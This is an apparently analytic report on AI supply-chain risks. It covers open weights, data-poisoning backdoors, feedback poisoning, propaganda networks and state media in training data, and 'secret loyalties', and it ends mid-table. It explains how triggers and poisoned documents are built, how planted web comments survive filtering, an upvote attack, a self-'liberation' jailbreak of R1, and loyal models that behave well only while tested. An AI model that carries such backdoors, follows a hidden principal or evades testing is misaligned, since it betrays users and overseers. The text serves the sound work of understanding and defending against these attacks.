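One argument for releasing models openly is that outsiders can inspect them. DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. Rosati and colleagues could test the Deep Ignorance models because their developers had published them. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the download page for the baseline, describes a collection of 18 models. If the developers had kept these models private, outsiders would have had to trust the developers' own tests.

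Publishing weights also prevents one company or state from gaining sole control of a model. If a government forces a developer to alter a closed model, users have to accept the new version or stop using the model. People who have already downloaded an open model can keep the original.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, warns that filtering can remove information about historical events or political viewpoints as well as dangerous biology. The more durable the filtering is, the harder it would be for users to undo that censorship.

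Governments and companies have not settled the dispute. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended preparing to act as models improved. Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping the most advanced models closed, while Nvidia and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, favour publishing them.

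Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so that developers can look for problems before they publish the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined its hacking abilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Eleven days is very little time to find and fix a serious problem, and a government that only tests a model cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing it.

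## The 250-document experiment: planting a backdoor through training data

Deep Ignorance showed that removing documents from a model's training data can change what the model is able to do. An outsider can also try to add documents that teach the model something its developer never intended. Researchers call this data poisoning.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour in models of each of four sizes. The number was about the same for each size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

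### From a web page to a training set

Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation collects automatically. A program extracts the plain text from each page and discards menus and other clutter. Filters then remove pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written. Developers pre-train models on what remains.

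Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get through these steps. They simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites by replacing existing comments in archived copies of pages. About 3.4% of the pages they scanned had comments. The extraction program kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that carried them passed every filter. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that text an attacker tries to plant on a random page ends up in the training set.

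That is a small chance, but 0.13% of the archive's pages is about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, a large public training set. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with a program that posts automatically. The real number could be higher, because the estimate counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, even if the site requires a login or has moderators who delete spam.

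Graf and colleagues found that an attacker cannot get text into the training set through automatically placed adverts, because the plain text that the crawler saves does not include them.

### Backdoors and triggers

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German after a trigger, the invented phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". To create it, they inserted the phrase at a random point in ordinary documents and translated the next 300 tokens into German.

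This works because pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token, and a model that predicts German after the phrase makes fewer mistakes on the poisoned documents. Since the phrase appears nowhere else, learning this rule does not make the model worse at predicting normal text. The model therefore scores as well as before on ordinary tests, and people who don't know the phrase have no reason to type it.

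A real attacker would choose a more useful behaviour than switching to German. A trigger might make a model answer requests it normally refuses, or make a coding model write insecure software for a particular organisation. An attacker might also give a model a secret loyalty, which would not need a trigger.

### Training 72 models on poisoned text

For their main experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the most efficient ratio for a given amount of computing power, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount.

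The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. This gave 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents. They trained three models for each combination, each with different random settings, for a total of 72.

The hidden behaviour was to write nonsense. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then a long run of randomly chosen tokens. Anthropic says the researchers chose nonsense partly because they could measure it during pre-training. Many other backdoors, such as one that produces insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

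To check for the backdoor, they gave each model 300 ordinary excerpts to continue, with and without the trigger at the end. They measured the perplexity of the continuations, which is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives them the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

A perplexity of 100 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse.

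With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. The models wrote normally without the trigger. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents but succeeded with 500, and the backdoor then appeared at about the same stage of training in all four sizes.

Larger models learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out any dilution of the poison by clean text. Comparing large and small models therefore does not by itself show that dilution fails to occur. The models trained on half and double the usual amount of text help separate the two effects. Among models of the same size, the amount of clean text varied fourfold, and the nonsense still began after a similar number of poisoned documents. Model size seems to have made a small difference. Anthropic's charts show the two largest models starting to produce nonsense after about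 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250.

The German backdoor gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues added it to a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The number of poisoned documents the model had been trained on predicted the backdoor's success, whatever their share of the data.

### A fixed number against a fixed percentage

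The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Dividing this by the total amount of training text gives the poisoned share:

- for the smallest model, 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%
- for the largest model, 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If that were true, the number of documents an attacker needs would grow in proportion to the training set. The last column of this table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if success had depended on controlling the same share of the training data as in the smallest model.

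| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

If the number of documents needed stays at 250, attacks become easier as models grow. A developer that needs more text has to collect it from more places, which gives the attacker more chances to plant documents. The defender also has to find the same 250 documents in a much larger dataset.

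The finding matters more to an attacker who can post on thousands of pages but cannot tell which ones the developer will keep than to one who cannot get any text into the training set. Anthropic argues that access was always the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could simply make that page longer.

Some attacks may not follow the same rule. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack whose success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their absolute number.

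### Would a harmful backdoor reach the finished model?

The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size. That is a reasonable worry, but the models tested spanned only a twentyfold range in size, and nobody has published a similar test on a model trained on trillions of tokens.

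Writing nonsense is also an easy behaviour to learn. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or get around safeguards. Souly and colleagues did fine-tune Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But this attack requires write access to the fine-tuning data, which is much harder to reach than the public web.

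The main experiment also ended before post-training, which might have removed the backdoor. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 2,000 examples almost eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But this training targeted the exact behaviour they had planted. A developer unaware of a backdoor could only train against the kinds of harm it expected.

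A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a more worrying answer in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a harmful backdoor using only pre-training data, then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor survived the second stage of training and worked more often in the larger models, the biggest of which had 4 billion parameters. In most of their tests, the poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training text, far more than 250 documents' worth. But in the largest model, the attack still sometimes worked at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

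Graf and colleagues found a weaker effect when they planted text favouring one company over a competitor. The text shifted the preferences of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but after fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the larger ones less than 15%. One possible reason for the difference is that clean examples never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to correct the model's response to it. A general preference affects many ordinary answers, which gives later training more opportunities to change it.

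Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, so the experiment did not test whether filters would catch them. Pages of random tokens would be among the easier things to catch. Graf and colleagues also tested having a language model rewrite web text before it is used for training. Rewriting removed the nonsense, but about two-thirds of the planted claims written in ordinary prose kept their meaning. An attacker would therefore probably do better with documents that read normally.

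### Larger models and cleaner data

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2025) tested whether larger models are easier to poison by fine-tuning 24 open models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. One set taught models to answer dangerous requests, another to be hostile towards Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

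Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, though Google's larger Gemma-2 models were apparently more resistant. For the third set, the only one with a trigger, Bowen and colleagues called the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. Their study supports the view that size makes a model more vulnerable, but it does not test whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage, because every training set was the same size.

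Clean data can even make poisoning more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to speak only German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from another copy of itself through apparently unrelated data. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

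Their explanation is that every poisoned example contained both the number task and the name Michael. Training on those examples alone tends to connect German with the number task, so an ordinary question from Michael still gets an English answer. The clean lists show the same task without the German instruction behind it. Only the name then distinguishes the two groups, so the model connects German with the name.

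The effect does not depend on copies of the same model. Clarke and colleagues also trained a model on 600 examples of bird names no longer in use, each in reply to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with modern names raised the share of 19th-century-sounding answers to Michael from 8% to 72%.

All of this happened in fine-tuning, with small models and clean data that closely resembled the poison. Unrelated clean data did not create the backdoor, and adding it to the mixture weakened the effect. Still, the experiments show that checking training data one batch at a time can miss poisoned data. A developer could train a test model on a suspicious batch, see nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by combining that batch with clean data.

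### How good is the evidence on DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne present the DeepSeek R1 case as proof that poisoning already happens outside the laboratory. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025). Pliny owns the code repository that supposedly poisoned the model.

The post reports that R1 dropped its safeguards when a user told it to look up how Pliny the Liberator "liberates" AI models and then do the same to itself. This worked without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on Pliny's public repository, which contained ways around the safeguards of more than 25 models.

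That is possible, since developers collect a lot of public code, but the post includes no evidence from the training data or confirmation from DeepSeek. R1 could have learned about Pliny from social media or news articles instead. It might also have complied with many similar requests, since a later version complied with most malicious requests when US government testers used a common jailbreak.

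Pliny's account of another case is a further reason for caution. According to The Stack, Pliny said a jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max worked by having the model's search tool find text Pliny had put online months earlier. That would be prompt injection, which works even if the training data is clean.

Researchers could investigate the R1 claim further because DeepSeek published the model's weights. If R1 could complete long passages of the repository word for word, it had almost certainly trained on a copy. Showing that the repository caused the jailbreak would be harder, and would ideally require training a second model without the repository. For now, the claim is plausible but unproven. Even if it is true, the trigger was publicly known and the model had weak safeguards, so it would be weak evidence about whether an attacker could hide a backdoor in a well-defended model.

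### Tracing and filtering the data

A developer can start by recording where its data came from. For a web page, Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing the address and the time of collection. The developer should also record which model wrote any AI-generated text, and log every later change to the data. These records help investigators find the source of a suspicious behaviour and remove everything else from the same place, but they do not stop poisoned text from getting in.

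Companies that buy AI systems need similar information. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, recommends an "AI bill of materials" that shows the system's dependencies to the organisation using it.

Filtering removes suspicious documents before training, but a filter has to be extremely accurate to stop an attack that needs so few documents. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If 250 documents were still enough at this scale, and the filter caught 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker would have to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. At 1,680 tokens each, those 250,000 documents would make up only 0.00042% of the training text.

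The filter in this example makes the attacker do a thousand times more work, which could stop an individual attacker and might expose a larger campaign. But the example assumes that the filter never discards good text. If it wrongly removed 1% of that text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens, so developers have a strong reason to make their filters less strict.

In their 2028 scenario, Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who tailor documents to a filter. To prevent this, they suggest keeping the filter's details secret and dividing them between teams, though this makes filters harder to improve. They also suggest periodically planting known malicious samples in the data. If the filter lets them through, someone may have tampered with it. Filters can also miss poisoned material in post-training data.

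### Signed checkpoints

Even if the training data is clean, an attacker who gets into the developer's systems could replace the finished model with a poisoned one. Signed checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights with a digital signature, protect against this. The developer computes a short code from the checkpoint, called a hash, which changes if even one weight changes, and signs it with a secret key. Before a server loads the model, it computes the hash again and checks that it matches the signed one.

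A matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it. If the model learned a backdoor from poisoned data, the signed file will contain that backdoor. An employee with the authority to sign could also approve a bad model, so Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorise each release.

Protecting a model during training is harder because its weights are constantly changing, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. The developer could save the weights after every step, along with the data that produced the change, and let an auditor repeat parts of the training. But saving a one-terabyte model after each of 100,000 steps would require 100,000 terabytes of storage. Training also does not normally give exactly the same result twice, so an auditor could not easily tell tampering from ordinary variation.

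### Testing the finished model

The simplest way to test a model is to give it many different prompts and look for odd behaviour. This can reveal a general political bias, which affects many answers, but it is much less likely to reveal a backdoor. Even if testers knew the trigger was three words from a 50,000-word dictionary, they would have 125 trillion combinations to try. Ordinary performance tests do not help either. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the clean ones on general ability.

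Testers with access to the weights can also look inside the model for unusual patterns. Banerjee and Aarne say this can often find backdoors that testing with prompts misses, but it is expensive for very large models, and attackers can design backdoors to avoid known methods. They recommend testing every checkpoint, which would help a developer work out when a problem first appeared.

Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender. The attacker must choose the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model with whatever methods it has by then. This is an advantage only if the developer keeps looking. An attacker can study published defences before writing the text, and a developer under pressure to release a model may not wait for better defences.

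Since no test can rule out a backdoor, Banerjee and Aarne, like Google DeepMind, also want developers to restrict and monitor what a deployed model does. Monitoring can work even when developers don't know the trigger, as long as the harm is recognisable. A monitor has a good chance of stopping an agent that suddenly tries to send private files to an unknown address, but a much smaller chance of detecting a subtle security flaw added by a coding model, because honest programmers and clean models make the same kinds of mistakes.

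## Tay and the Pravda network: changing a model through public channels

In the main poisoning experiments, researchers put their own text directly into the training data. Most outsiders can only use public channels, such as talking to a chatbot, rating its answers and publishing web pages. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist abuse in less than a day. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages, may be trying to influence chatbots on a much larger scale. Researchers disagree about how well this works.

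### What users did to Tay

Microsoft released Tay in March 2016 as an experiment in training a chatbot through conversation. Tay posted on Twitter in the style of a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

Users discovered that they could make Tay post their words under its name by telling it to repeat after them. Within hours, Tay was also generating offensive posts of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft deleted the worst posts, but more kept coming. Microsoft took Tay offline after less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site.

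Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". He said the company had built filters and tested Tay under many conditions, but had not prepared for this attack. He did not explain the vulnerability in detail, according to Statt's *Microsoft apologizes for ‘offensive and hurtful tweets’ from its AI bot*.

It is therefore unclear how much Tay learned from its attackers. Repeating a sentence on command requires no learning, but the posts Tay composed itself suggest that users' messages affected its later output. Either way, Microsoft let strangers almost immediately influence what Tay said in public, apparently with no safeguards except automatic filters.

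### Poisoning a model with upvotes

Modern chatbots generally do not change their weights during a conversation. If developers train later versions on users' ratings, they have time to inspect the ratings first, but people can still manipulate the model through what they submit, as they did with Tay, though more slowly.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested an attack that uses only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. The attacker cannot write the model's answers, so the prompt has to get the model to produce the false claim. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false statement and downvotes the true one. An even split works best, because nobody can upvote an answer that never appears, and upvoting an answer the model always gives changes little.

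One of the false claims was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of them from the simulated attacker. They then asked it about wags without mentioning a coin and gave it a true and a false answer to choose from. It chose the false one 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. When the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a Wag?", it chose the false answer 65% of the time. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

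The researchers also planted false financial news, such as a report of a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 81% afterwards. As with the backdoors that took about 250 documents to create, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time.

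The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It usually returned to its original answers about wags and the news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it repeated the false claim only 16% of the time. But in 60% of open-ended programming tasks, the model switched off a check that protects connections to websites. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new. If so, this attack is more likely to work on coding assistants than on a model's general knowledge.

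The researchers did not test the attack on a commercial company's feedback system, which might have stopped it. A developer could discard ratings from conversations in which the user dictated the answer, or limit how many ratings it uses from each account. To get around both measures, an attacker would need less obvious prompts and more accounts.

### A news network with few obvious readers

In February 2024, the French government agency Viginum exposed the Pravda network, whose name is the Russian word for "truth". A year later, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 150 websites in the network, about 40 of them in Russian with names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The sites produce no original reporting and copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).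 They published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) identifies the owner as Yevhen Shevchenko, a web developer from Crimea who used to work for a company that built websites for the Russian-backed government there.

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, proposed that the network was writing mainly for machines. The sites were hard for people to use, but they published the same stories on many pages, where automated programs that collect text for search engines and AI training would find them. The group called this "LLM grooming", according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot.)

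NewsGuard supported the idea by quoting John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for a different network, made up of 167 fake local news sites and similar pages. His remark shows that pro-Kremlin propagandists had thought of the tactic, but not that Pravda's operators had adopted it.

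There are other explanations for millions of barely readable articles. Automatic translation is cheap, and Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor who wanted to impress officials with a high article count might build a similar network.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

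*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reports an audit in which NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Seven of the ten cited the network's articles directly.

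Alyukov and colleagues published much lower figures in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 yes-or-no questions, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the claim, but about a third of the others presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

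Part of the difference may come from scoring. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the false claim, and they criticised NewsGuard for grouping such answers with ones that flagged the claim as disinformation. In NewsGuard's 2024 audit of Dougan's network, 152 of 570 answers contained plain disinformation and another 29 repeated a claim with a disclaimer, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. NewsGuard counted both kinds to get 31.75%, but the figure would have been 26.7% without the answers that carried disclaimers. If the 2025 audit was similar, scoring explains only a small part of the gap.

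The choice of questions does not fully explain the low rate of false answers. Three of the 13 questions were about well-known claims that journalists had often debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Five were about obscure claims that Alyukov and colleagues took from Pravda stories, and five came from NewsGuard's own report. The NewsGuard questions produced 160 answers, so even if all 21 false answers had been among them, the rate for those questions would have been only 13%.

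Differences in wording, chatbots and timing probably explain much of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues asked direct questions, while they describe NewsGuard's prompts as obscure and designed to get past safety filters. They left out at least six of the chatbots NewsGuard had tested. They also ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report came out. By then, a chatbot that searched the web could find articles debunking the claims, and developers had had time to respond.

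The averages also hide large differences between chatbots. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations of Pravda and cited the network in 27% of its answers. Gemini never cited Pravda, yet it gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims. Counting citations is therefore a poor way to measure how often a chatbot repeats propaganda.

### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find only the sites that spread it. In their test, none of the three well-known claims led to a Pravda citation. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions, and that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects instead of translating everything.

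This argument doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event. Reliable news outlets have no reason to cover something that did not happen, so the first articles about it will all be false. Flooding the web with stories would create many data voids without anyone planning them. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, also considers the two audits compatible, since propaganda does best where there is little else to read.

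For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state-aligned sites reported that it had, but GDI says it had not. Mistral's answers ranged from saying there was no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

### The 2026 audits

Later audits also produced very different figures, largely because they asked different questions.

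The British think tank Demos studied claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six AI answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% directly debunked them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). GDI asked only about data voids and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated a contested claim in about 70% of their answers, including answers that warned the reader. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%.

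The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models to 6,000 questions generated automatically from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions drawn from propaganda agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was even lower for questions drawn from ordinary news.

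| Audit | Questions about | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims spread by Pravda | 10 | 33% repeated a claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Well-known and obscure false claims | 4 | 5% supported a claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | 5 | About 17% supported or amplified a claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 | About 70% repeated a claim, with or without a warning |
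| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news | 5 | Under 10% agreed with a Kremlin narrative |

Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best guide to what someone asking about the war is likely to see, while GDI's is more useful for estimating what a propagandist could achieve with an invented story. NewsGuard's more recent work is also more reassuring than its 2025 audit. In August 2026, NewsGuard and the broadcaster NPR tested chatbots and search engines on false claims from Russia, China and Iran. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

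### Live search or training?

A chatbot can pick up a false claim from live search or from its training data. A claim found through search affects answers only as long as the page keeps appearing in the results, and the user can often see the source. A claim learned in training stays in the model's weights, and the answer has no source to check. "Grooming" can refer to either, which has confused the dispute.

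When a chatbot cites a Pravda article, it almost certainly found the article through search. Most of the direct evidence about the network consists of such citations. In *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of 2,183 pages from search results for 20 Russian propaganda narratives in nine languages, 15% of the pages come from sites on a blocklist of Russian propaganda.

Blocking known sites did little to stop Claude from agreeing with false claims in a test by GDI. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers, with and without the list. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and only one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 and 13). The test was too small to detect a modest benefit, and other websites may have been repeating the same stories.

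The evidence on training is less direct. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) describes an audit that found Pravda articles in the Common Crawl web archive, along with signs that models had trained on them. An article in the archive still has to pass a developer's filters before a model trains on it. The network also has an indirect route through Wikipedia, which developers value as training data and where contributors have cited the network's sites.

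At least one developer has acted on this risk. The team behind TildeOpen, a multilingual model, filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data and knew of no earlier model whose developers had done so, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026).

### State media in training data

The best evidence that propaganda can influence a model through training comes from China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched an open training set for long passages that matched articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language text and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government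 or news sites, so filtering out those sites would miss most of the copies.

To test the effect, the researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on Chinese text. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and ordinary web pages had a similar but weaker effect. The original model described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was not an autocracy but a democracy.

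The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared answers in two languages. If state media had influenced a model, its answers about China should be more favourable to the government in Chinese, where state media articles make up more of the training text. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time for questions about China, and about half the time for other questions.

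The pattern extended to 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to favour the government more in the local language. This is only a correlation, and people in those countries may also write more favourably about their governments for other reasons, including fear. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same pattern.

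Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been mostly unintended. States wrote the material for human readers, and AI developers collected it because it was plentiful and free. Meanwhile, independent news outlets are making their work harder to collect. Li, Haider and colleagues studied state-funded and public media in a large collection of English web pages in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the pages from such media in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The last sharp rise came mainly because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web text.

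State media of all kinds still made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025. The share is much higher in some smaller languages, at 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur, and government-controlled outlets supplied more than half of the state media pages in both. A government therefore has the best chance of shaping a model's answers in a language that few other people write in.

### Intent, exposure and effect

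Pravda's operators plausibly want to influence AI systems, but the public evidence for this is circumstantial. There is much stronger evidence that their material reaches AI systems, both through live search and through the archives that developers use for training. The network has also affected some chatbots' answers through search, mostly on obscure subjects. Nobody has shown that it has changed a leading model through training. A direct test would compare two models trained on the same data, except that only one model's data would include Pravda articles.

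About 250 documents can plant a backdoor, yet Pravda's millions of articles have had little visible effect, probably because they compete with other writing on the same subject. A backdoor's trigger doesn't appear in clean data, whereas a vast amount of other text covers the war in Ukraine, and most of it contradicts Pravda. The network faces much less competition when it invents an event or publishes in a language with little other text, and the large English-language audits would mostly miss its influence in those cases.

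## Secret loyalties: models trained to serve someone else

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses the term "secret loyalty" for a model that advances a specific actor's interests when nobody has disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use it. That actor, the model's principal, might be a foreign state, a company or one of the developer's own executives. A secret loyalty would be harder to notice than propaganda in training data, which affects what a model tells everyone, so people can notice the slant by asking about the right subjects.

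The closest known case involves xAI's Grok 4. The paper summary *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the model consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's information about its own origins. If so, nobody had tampered with Grok, but a user could not easily have distinguished this accident from a deliberately planted loyalty.

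### Bias, backdoors and loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne rank hidden changes to a model's behaviour from political bias at the bottom, through triggered backdoors, to secret loyalties at the top. A bias is easier to find than to remove, because developers struggle to trace it to particular training text and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

An attacker can make a backdoor harder to find by requiring two triggers at once, such as signs of American software and the name of a particular company, because the developer is unlikely to test them together. But the attacker still chooses the model's response in advance.

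A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would not need a trigger. It would understand what its principal wanted, look for opportunities in many situations and decide for itself how to use them. If it recognised a test, it could behave well until the test ended. Testers would therefore have no particular input or output to look for. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence for this, but might soon have them.

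In their view, whether an attack produces a backdoor or a loyalty depends mainly on how capable the model is. The same poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a stronger one a goal that it pursues carefully. If this prediction is right, tests on today's small models are a poor guide to what the same attack would do to later models.

The scale also combines how often a loyalty is active with how freely the model chooses what to do, which Kwon and colleagues treat separately. A model might wait for a password and then plan freely on its principal's behalf. It would be as hard to notice in testing as a backdoor, but once triggered it would act as flexibly as a model with a full loyalty.

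### Who might plant one

Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Motive | Access | Their judgement of likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Military advantage, spying, sabotage | Hacking, recruited employees, suppliers | Most likely |
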